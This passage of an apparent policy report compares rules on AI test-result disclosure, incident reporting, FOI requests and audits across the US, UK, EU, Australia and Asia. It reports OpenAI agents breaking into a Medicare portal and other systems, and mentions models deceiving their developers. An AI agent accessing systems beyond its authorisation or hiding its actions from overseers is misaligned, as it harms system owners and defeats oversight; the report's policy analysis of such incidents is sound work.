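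A developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement should meet both conditions. The ruling probably changed less for CAISI than for other agencies, because the federal appeals court in Washington had been applying a lenient test to voluntary submissions since 1992.

But Exemption 4 covers only information "obtained from a person", and a government tester produces much of its information itself. Suppose CAISI runs a hacking test 40 times on a model supplied by its developer, and the model succeeds in 12 runs. CAISI measured that success rate itself. To withhold it under Exemption 4, the agency would have to show that releasing it would reveal confidential information from the developer. That argument is stronger for a description of the model's safeguards than for a score.

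Since 2016, to withhold a record, an agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York decided in *Seife v. FDA* that, for Exemption 4, this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. The requester wanted a drug maker's clinical trial records and lost because the agency and the company had shown how competitors could use them.

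Exemption 4 has no public-interest test like the one in Britain's section 43, so a strong public interest in disclosing a model's dangers would not override it. The developer also gets a chance to object before the agency releases the records, and can sue to stop the release. The table shows how both laws apply to the records a test is likely to produce.

| Record | Likely British exemption | Likely US exemption |
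|---|---|---|
| Developer's confidential description of the model | Sections 41 and 43 | Exemption 4 |
| Terms of access | Section 43, in part | Exemption 4, in part |
| Transcripts of successful attacks | Section 24, or section 23 if they relate to a security service | Exemption 1, if classified |
| Scores measured by the tester | Section 22A before publication; section 24 for the most sensitive | Exemption 4 only if they reveal the developer's information |
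| Emails about whether to publish | Section 35 or 36 | Exemption 5, for internal deliberations |

The scores from CAISI's tests are the record most worth requesting. No published American ruling appears to deal with CAISI's test results, so one can only guess how a court would treat them.

### Public inventories of AI use

When governments use AI, they publish more, but mostly about what a system is for. US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list theirs. The combined inventory for 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses. Agencies must test "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect people's benefits or safety, before using them, and the inventory shows whether they have done so but does not include the results.

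Britain's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Government policy, not statute, requires central departments to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The form is more detailed than the American one and covers the model, its performance and its risks. Departments were slow to complete it, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025.

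A records request can speed up disclosure. The Department for Work and Pensions refused to list the AI tools it planned to add to the register, saying it would publish the information later. The ICO (2025) rejected that reason in September 2025 and ordered the department to release the list within 30 days. The requester got the names of the tools before the department was ready to publish them, but not the records about how the tools work.

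The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who receives public benefits. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers must register these systems, and public authorities must register their use of them. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in a part of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. In this part, providers need not describe a system's data and operating logic, and police forces need not add the summary of its effect on fundamental rights that other public users must publish.

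| Inventory | The model | Its tests | Its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | Purpose and often the supplier; not always the exact model | Whether the agency tested a high-impact system | No standard entry |
| British records | Type of model and supplier | Performance, as the department describes it | Expected risks, but no list of incidents |
| EU database, public part | Name, purpose, data and operating logic | Declaration that the system meets the rules, but no test results | Whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it |
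| EU database, non-public part | Name and purpose | No test results | Whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it |

These inventories all contain little information about frontier models. An entry describes a product, such as an assistant for drafting letters, and the supplier can replace the underlying model without changing the product's purpose. The entry could stay the same even if the new model invents facts more often.

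The inventories also omit most casual use. An official who asks a chatbot to explain a term isn't running a decision-making tool, so requesting the conversation may be the only way to learn of such use.

### A minister's ChatGPT history

In January 2025, someone asked DSIT for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had said publicly that he used ChatGPT for his job. The department refused on 11 February. In *Response: Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), it explained that the history mixed personal and official conversations, and that only the official ones counted as information it held, whoever owned the account. It said that separating them in the full export would cost more than £600, the legal limit for a government department, equivalent to 24 hours of work.

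The department then suggested a request it could answer, which was for a plain text copy of the prompts and responses Kyle had made as secretary of state. DSIT received a request in those words the same day and released the conversations on 11 March, 56 days after the original request.

*Response: Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions and ChatGPT's answers. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which of them had the most listeners. He also asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, what digital inclusion meant (twice), and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics. The answer on business adoption lists ten reasons and cites no evidence.

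Readers can therefore judge the answers, which an inventory would not have allowed. But the release omits the dates of the conversations and the model version, and it does not show whether Kyle used any of the advice. The export also included a metadata file, which the department had said would be expensive to convert. No one outside the department could check how it had separated official questions from personal ones.

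The release did not lead to routine disclosure. In *Response: ChatGPT history for ministers in DSIT* (2025), DSIT refused a request for four other ministers' conversations with ChatGPT and similar systems. It said it held relevant information but the request was vexatious, a legal term that here meant too burdensome. Yet in answer to another request that April, DSIT said its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. Both answers could be true if the ministers had used a different chatbot. DSIT also said its searches had returned a large volume of unrelated material, so it may have searched more widely than the requester intended.

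DSIT found no transcripts of ministers' ChatGPT conversations through government email accounts, according to *FOI2025-00220* (2025). In *Response: Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025), it refused a request covering all UK ministers on cost grounds. It advised the requester to name a minister, a chatbot and a range of dates, which is difficult for someone who doesn't already know which minister uses which chatbot.

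### Later rulings and guidance

The most helpful ruling for requesters concerns the British tax authority, HMRC. In December 2023, Tom Elsbury asked HMRC for records about generative AI. He suspected that HMRC was using the technology in letters about tax relief for research, partly because some had American spellings. HMRC refused to confirm or deny that it held any records. In 2025, a tribunal ruled in Elsbury's favour, finding that the need for openness about AI in tax decisions outweighed the harm HMRC predicted, which the tribunal considered speculative, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*.

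In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal ordered HMRC to say within 35 working days, subject to any appeal, whether it held the information. If it did, HMRC could still either release the information or claim another exemption. The tribunal's decisions do not bind later tribunals, and this case did not concern an individual official's chat history.

An authority may also hold no information to disclose. In December 2025, the ICO accepted that the Home Office probably held none of the information requested about its use of ChatGPT (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2025).

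Staff conversations with chatbots count as public records if someone keeps them. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* advises authorities that the Freedom of Information Act covers both the prompts staff write for work and the answers they receive. If the tool stores past conversations, the authority must search them when someone requests them, and it can't withhold an answer merely because the chatbot got something wrong. In the United States, public broadcasters in Washington State used state law in 2025 to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from city officials in Everett and Bellingham.

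The ICO also tells authorities to move official conversations from the chatbot to their own record systems and to decide how long to keep them. Until an authority does so, whether a conversation survives depends largely on the settings of the official's account. Once someone has requested a conversation, deleting it to avoid releasing it is a criminal offence, but the offence does not cover an official who used a temporary chat months before the request.

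## Disclosure duties in the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Asia

Outside the United States and the EU, a developer that learns its model has misbehaved can often decide whether to tell anyone. Vietnam requires reports of serious AI incidents, and China has very short deadlines for reporting damage to computer networks. South Korea makes developers of the largest models send risk assessments to a ministry. The UK, Australia, Canada and Japan rely mainly on older laws about data breaches and on companies' cooperation, although Australia plans to legislate in 2027. None of these countries requires a developer to publish the results of its safety tests.

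### The United Kingdom

As of autumn 2026, the UK had no law on frontier models. Developers there do not have to report AI incidents as such, or file or publish their test results. Existing regulators instead apply their own laws to AI. At least 13 have some responsibility for AI, but none deals only with it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

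Whether anyone must report therefore depends on the kind of damage. A company must usually report a personal data breach to the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the EU. The manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI must report serious incidents to the medicines regulator. Neither rule would apply if a model hid its actions from its developer without affecting personal data.

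The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described this gap well before the break-ins of 2026. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane warned that the government would miss several kinds of incident, including misaligned agents, misuse in weapons development, harm from AI companions and failures in the government's own systems. His warning about misaligned agents has held up well. He recommended starting with the government's own failures, which departments could add to their existing public records of algorithmic tools. He also cited more than 10,000 AI safety incidents reported in the news since 2014, but that figure covers deployed AI systems of every kind and is weak evidence about frontier models.

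The Labour government came to power with a manifesto commitment on the safety of frontier models. According to a transcript published by the UK Parliament, one witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the consultation on the promised bill had been delayed, and that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. In June 2026, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, was still asking the government for its view of the case for a cross-sector bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026).

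In September 2026, the UK parliamentary committee behind the inquiry *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The inquiry had asked what regulation might be needed to protect human rights when companies develop and use AI. The government can reject the recommendation, and even if it accepts, a bill designed around human rights might do more about a biased recruitment tool than about a model that deceives its developer, unless it also includes a duty to report incidents.

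For now, the AI Security Institute's voluntary testing and the companies' own publications fill part of the gap. British readers can also use the public transparency reports that California requires.

### Australian law at the time of the Medicare breach

Australian law did not clearly require OpenAI to tell anyone when one of its agents got into a Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at a parliamentary hearing that they could choose whether to notify the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

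Australia's main reporting duty was the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme. Under OAIC's *When to report a data breach*, guidance from the national privacy regulator, an organisation must notify the regulator and the people affected when three conditions are met:

- someone gains unauthorised access to personal information that the organisation holds, or the organisation loses or wrongly discloses it
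- this is likely to cause serious harm to at least one person
- the organisation has not been able to prevent that risk

The Medicare case failed the first condition for two reasons. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, held the data, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information. Other Australian laws require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). But such rules apply mainly to the organisation that suffers the intrusion, and Services Australia did not know it had suffered one.

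A year earlier, a study that drew on 64 specialists in AI and public policy had found that no Australian regulator was dealing with the risks of general-purpose AI, according to EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). This was a press release from campaigners for regulation, but the Medicare case supported its main point.

Documents tabled in parliament show how OpenAI reported a Medicare breach when no rule required it to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

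A reporting law could have specified when the notice was due and where to send it. A limit of 72 hours from 12 August would have made the notice due on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent it. The limit would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks between the breach and when OpenAI recorded it.

At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the rest of the delay was because the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He said it now thought it better to notify people with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Some of these incidents may have been minor,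 but the publicly known cases are probably a small part of the total.

Kwon and David Masters, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, both said they would be open to a legal duty to report. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply" and that a law could supply one. Supporting a duty was easy before anyone had drafted a definition, and a company that sincerely wanted a clear rule could still argue for a narrow one.

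### Australia's planned law

As recently as April 2026, Australia still planned to build on existing law. In Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), ministers told the Senate that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. On 10 November, the government announced that it would legislate for frontier AI companies and set up a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six proposed duties:

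- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the government of incidents "rapidly"
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

The frameworks are the only documents on this list that the companies would clearly have to publish. The announcement leaves unclear whether the results of the independent evaluations would be public. It sets no deadline for incident reports, does not define an incident, and describes frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge. Piper Alderman notes that the eventual test for frontier AI could use computing power, capability, revenue or something else.

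The government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare case, and these give a better idea of what companies might have to report. One is to consider compulsory, time-bound reporting that covers "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Another is to explore ways to support reports of near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). If the law followed this wording, a developer would have to report a break-in by its agents even if nobody was injured, which would be much wider than California's definition. However, the government has agreed only to consider compulsory reporting, and it has not released the review itself.

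The same review suggests a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the offence would apply when a company's model does harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". One reason for such an offence is that existing law fits autonomous agents poorly. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report based on Australian coverage, says government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law.

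A criminal offence could also discourage companies from reporting. The parliamentary committee's final report, which followed in late November, proposes "limited-use" protection to address this. If a company had to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not use that information as grounds for a penalty. They could still investigate independently and rely on other evidence, much as US aviation regulators can. Piper Alderman pointed out in November that the government's announcement had not mentioned such protection, although the government had accepted a recommendation to explore it.

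The committee also wants outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). It suggests that companies training models overseas could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. The best-known frontier developers train their models abroad, so without such an arrangement the rule would miss most of the work it is meant to cover. In its early advice in October, the committee had already recommended that such evaluators report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

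None of the official proposals specifies how much of an incident report would be public. In *AI near misses*, Tsipursky suggests a public register of standard summaries, with fuller reports going to regulators in confidence. Each entry would describe the system's purpose, the failure, how someone noticed it, what prevented greater harm and whether the system is still in use. This would reveal far more than the yearly totals planned in the American states. But his examples are mostly automated decisions about benefits and jobs, and the kind of summary that is safe to publish in those cases might expose a security flaw in a case like Medicare.

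The committee's 46 recommendations do not change the law by themselves. In September, an assistant minister expected a bill by the end of the year, but by November the government was planning to introduce it in 2027. Australia is therefore likely to start that year with much the same reporting duties it had when the agent entered the Medicare portal.

### Canada and the duty to warn police

A Canadian bill introduced in 2022 contained an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have required the person responsible for a "high-impact" system to notify a minister if the system's use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

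This left federal privacy law as the main source of reporting duties. An organisation must tell the Privacy Commissioner as soon as feasible about a breach of personal information under its control, if the breach creates a real risk of significant harm. As in Australia, the duty falls on whoever controls the data, so it would not normally apply to a developer whose agent broke into someone else's system. Canada also has a voluntary code from 2023, under which companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI should publish information about what their systems can and cannot do, and keep a database of incidents reported after release. The code does not require them to show that database to the government.

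In early 2026, Canadians debated a different kind of report, in which an AI company alerts the police about a user. In February, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over its violent content. Staff had considered alerting the police, but the company decided that the activity did not show the credible and imminent threat its policy required. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned company representatives to Ottawa, and OpenAI said it would refer more cases to the police.

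Canadian privacy law allowed OpenAI to tell the police about the account. An organisation may disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, and it may report a suspected crime to the authorities on its own initiative. The law doesn't require these disclosures, so OpenAI's policy determined whether the company would alert the police.

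The argument for a legal duty is that a company should not decide alone how much danger justifies calling the police. The main objection is that a duty would produce too many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million Canadian users and its filters flag one in 10,000 for violent conversations. The police would receive 1,000 names, and if only one of those people was planning an attack, the other 999 would have come under suspicion for fiction, dark jokes or a mental health crisis. Human reviewers could shorten the list, but they would be making much the same judgement that OpenAI's staff made in 2025.

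A duty to warn would also reveal little about AI safety, because it concerns what a user might do, not how the model behaved. The police could learn that someone had described a shooting without learning whether the model had refused to help. The American state laws would not have required the developer to disclose the model's response either, because the attack fits none of their four kinds of critical safety incident.

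### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, already require a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity to act against the user, keep records and report the matter to the authorities. This duty applies however minor the illegal activity is. A provider must also report illegal content that its model produces, and Chinese law defines illegal content broadly enough to include much political speech.

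The same measures require providers to file a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it is offered to the public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general chatbots. The provider submits a security assessment and other documents, including the questions it used for testing.

A technical standard issued in 2024 explains what regulators expect from these tests. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. If staff check a sample of 1,000 answers by hand, at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The provider also tests whether the model refuses questions it should refuse and answers those it should answer. The regulator therefore receives more test material than California does, but the listed risks are mostly about content, such as threats to state power, discrimination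 and breaches of privacy. The standard doesn't require providers to test whether a model can evade its developer's control.

The regulator publishes lists of approved services with each provider's name, location and filing number, but it does not publish the assessments or scores. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only for research or internal work, because such models are not offered to the public.

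China has a separate law for cybersecurity incidents. Measures in force since 1 November 2025 apply to anyone who runs a network or provides services through one in China. The deadline depends on who is reporting:

- one hour for operators of critical information infrastructure
- two hours for central government bodies
- four hours for other network operators

California's 15-day deadline is 90 times as long as the four hours that would apply to an ordinary company in China. However, the Chinese duty applies only to incidents above a certain size, such as those that expose the personal data of more than a million people or cause direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). An operator that doesn't yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and add the rest later. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, it must also submit a final report on the causes, the damage and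 the lessons.

These reports go to the authorities, and the measures do not require anyone to publish them. Operators that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time can receive lighter penalties or none, so China already has a form of the safe harbour that researchers have proposed for frontier AI.

If a Chinese developer's agent broke into another company, the victim would have to report the attack once the damage was large enough. The measures are less clear about whether the developer would have to report it, since its own network might be unharmed. They also do not cover a model that deceives its developer without damaging a network, its data or the services that run on it.

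### South Korea, Japan and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and sets specific duties for developers of high-compute models. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not require developers to publish these results, and it sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident.

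The threshold is 10^26 computing operations, the same order of magnitude as in the American states. The decree that implements the Act also requires that the system use the most advanced technology and that its risks be capable of seriously affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. Officials reportedly said when the law took effect that no existing model met all the conditions, which would mean the duty initially covered nobody. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

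Japan's AI promotion law of May 2025 imposes no comparable duties. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures, and the government may study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance and advice. Because the law contains no penalties, a developer that refused to explain an incident could not be fined under it, but would risk its reputation and its relationship with officials.

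Japan's data-protection law, like those elsewhere, covers personal information. A company normally has three to five days to send a first report of a serious breach and 30 days to send a full one, or 60 days if someone may have caused the breach deliberately.

Vietnam has gone further than either country. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect on 1 March 2026, requires the developer and provider of a system to promptly fix, suspend or withdraw it after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. Organisations that use the system must also record and report the incident. Unlike most of the American definitions, which require an injury first, Vietnam's definition includes events that risk causing significant harm to people, property, cybersecurity or public order, so some near misses should count.

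It is unclear how much this duty will reveal about frontier models. The law leaves much of the detail to government decrees, and until a decree or practice defines "promptly", it could mean hours or weeks. Vietnam would also need to persuade large foreign developers to report events on servers outside the country. High-risk systems must undergo an assessment of their compliance with the law, but developers need not publish their test results.

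### Voluntary reporting across borders

Two international schemes call for more disclosure from developers than these national laws do. The first is the set of promises sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. They agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. They also agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and to explain how they would keep their models below it. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but were supposed to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

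Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By late 2025, METR had counted only twelve companies with published frameworks, and the commitments set no penalty for failing to publish one. California has since made the central promise a legal duty for large American developers, but it remains voluntary for signatories below the American and European thresholds. The Seoul commitments did not require companies to tell governments about particular incidents.

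The second scheme is based on the Hiroshima Process code, a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 governments agreed on in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The code encourages companies to publish reports on their systems and share information about incidents. In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire in which companies explain how they follow the code. The OECD publishes the answers online and asks participants to update them every year.

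The OECD's first analysis, in September 2025, covered twenty organisations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had filed, as had Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. The Japanese filings are especially useful because Japanese law requires so little disclosure. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers were not among the first participants.

The filings contain little detail about evaluations. The questionnaire covers how companies identify risks, test and protect their systems, and manage incidents, so the answers describe general methods. A company might write that it tests for cyberattack skills and hires outside experts, without saying which model it tested, how many tasks it set or how often the model succeeded. A company that releases five models in a year can cover them all in one filing. Companies do not have to list their incidents, and the OECD does not verify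 the answers.

The filings show whether a company claims to have a process for reporting incidents. To judge whether the process works, a reader would need to know what the company did after a real failure. In August 2026, after it had filed, OpenAI had to work out whom to tell about the Medicare breach.

### The three questions by country

| Country | Must a developer report an AI incident? | Must it file or publish test results? | What fills the gap? |
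|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No general duty; older laws cover harms such as data breaches | No | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute; company publications |
| Australia | No; the government plans a duty | No; the government plans independent evaluation and published frameworks | Voluntary notices; data-breach law |
| Canada | No AI-specific duty in early 2026 | No | Privacy law; a voluntary code; company policies on alerting police |
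| China | Yes, for illegal content and use; network operators must also report larger cybersecurity incidents | Filed with the regulator for many public services; not published | Public lists of approved services, without scores |
| South Korea | The AI Basic Act sets no deadline for individual incidents | Risk-assessment results go to the ministry for models that meet the threshold; not published | Cybersecurity and data-breach laws |
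| Japan | No | No | Cooperation with the government; Hiroshima filings; data-breach law |
| Vietnam | Yes, for serious incidents, including some near misses | High-risk systems need an assessment; no duty to publish test results | Government decrees that supply the details |

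## Who checks that the records are true and complete

A developer can disclose only what it has tested, noticed and written down. If its engineers gave a model poor tools in a hacking test, the low score in its system card would be accurate but misleading. The new laws in California, New York and Illinois give regulators little power to check how a developer got such a score. They rely mainly on penalties, on employees who speak up and, in Illinois from 2028, on auditors the developer hires. The European Commission can demand documents and test models itself.

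### Penalties for false statements and broken promises

All three state laws ban frontier developers from saying anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception was a late change to SB 53, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

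The exception applies only to statements. A large developer that honestly misreads its framework and breaks it has still violated the law, although the size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

A large developer can also be penalized for failing to publish a required document or report an incident and, in Illinois, for failing to commission an audit. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, including repeat violations. In New York and Illinois, the cap is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's SB 53 originally set a maximum of $10 million. The first version of New York's law allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

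If a large developer released four models without transparency reports and a court treated each release as a separate violation, the developer could owe up to $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. The first version of New York's law would have allowed up to $100 million. But none of the laws defines what counts as one violation, so a company that repeated a false claim in ten documents could argue that it had committed only one.

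Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. Someone injured by a model cannot sue under these laws over a false safety claim, though other laws may allow a suit. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk also breaks the law but faces no penalty under it. General laws against deceptive business practices might still apply.

An attorney general also has to find out about a violation before acting on it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. This seems right for false statements about test results, because the evidence is in logs that nobody outside the company can read.

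### Employees who report their employer

The people who ran the tests are the most likely to know if a system card is wrong. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The developer also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that the information showed such a danger or violation.

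The law protects employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not protect employees who report to a journalist or to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' incident reports.

California makes it fairly easy for a covered employee to win in court. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A company that dismissed the employee a week after the report, with no record of earlier complaints about the employee's work, would struggle to prove this. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

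Large developers must also let covered employees report problems anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee who made the report every month on any investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. A director or officer accused in a report is not shown that report.

The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, so an engineer outside the safety team who saw something dangerous but lawful would have less protection. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill's protections before it passed, although developers often hire outsiders to test their models by attacking them.

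Illinois copied most of these rules and added its own emergency agency to the list of protected recipients. It also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law. The Act's general clauses protect disclosures to particular recipients, such as government agencies and supervisors, but the new clause, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, does not specify a recipient. An employee who told a newspaper about a violation could therefore argue that the new clause protects them, though a court might apply the general clauses' limits to it.

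New York has no such rules in its AI law. The original act protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers, but the amendment removed the whole section, as Cooley notes. The state's general labour law still protects workers who report illegal conduct or a substantial danger to the public, but it does not require AI companies to run an anonymous channel or keep the employee informed.

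### Illinois's yearly audits

A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's result.

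The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". For company accounts, that phrase refers to a detailed set of professional rules. Frontier AI has no equivalent yet, and the Act does not name one. An auditor who interviewed managers for a week and one who spent three months comparing raw logs with published results could both claim to meet the standard.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The auditor's report has to cover the following:

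- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to improve
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- who carried out the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the method and the kinds of information reviewed

Law firms disagree about how much of this report the public will see. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the developer must publish a "high-level summary" and give the authorities a copy of the report on request. Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* say the developer must publish both a summary and a redacted copy.

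The enacted text supports the second reading. Section 10(d)(4)(A) requires the developer to publish a high-level summary "and a copy of the third party's report with appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General without waiting for a request. The confusion may come from the statute's next paragraph, which gives both authorities access to the redacted report on request.

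The audit checks compliance only with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check directly whether the developer reported every critical safety incident. But the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor can check whether the developer followed that process.

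Also, an auditor checks only whether the company kept its promises, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. But Section 10 contains the ban on misleading statements too, so a thorough auditor could compare a system card with the full assessment behind it. Of the three states' laws, only Illinois's requires someone outside the company to make that comparison.

The public may have to wait for the first audit results because the Act specifies when a developer must start hiring auditors but sets no deadline for finishing an audit. If an audit starts in June 2028 and takes eight months, the report could appear in March 2029.

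California has tried to organise the market for outside assessors through two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Early versions of SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify developers' precautions. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, though a register would not in itself oblige frontier developers to hire one. A specialist interviewed by CIO Dive said that California's planned framework would help businesses find assessors, and called it a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. A register could help Illinois too, because developers will need to find auditors with the right skills before 2028.

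### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The AI Office can talk to the provider first, which may help the Commission avoid requesting irrelevant files.

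Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if the answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It could therefore repeat a developer's hacking test with better tools and see whether the score rises.

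The European Commission can fine a provider that refuses access or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 200 times New York's limit for a repeat violation. The American laws mostly penalise missing documents, misleading statements and failures to follow a framework, rather than incomplete answers.

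Constantin reported that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about their 2026 incidents. The AI Office therefore did not simply accept what the companies chose to send, but their answers are not public, so it is unclear whether it obtained a complete account.

The table compares the checks in the four sets of rules.

| Check | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
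| Compulsory outside audit of compliance | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No |
| Power in the AI law to demand further evidence | No | The regulator can add reporting duties by rule | Only a redacted copy of the audit report | Yes |
| Power in the AI law to test the model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Special rules for safety staff | General law only | Special rules for safety staff; all employees for violations | EU whistleblower directive |
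| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The METR and Redwood investigation of OpenAI

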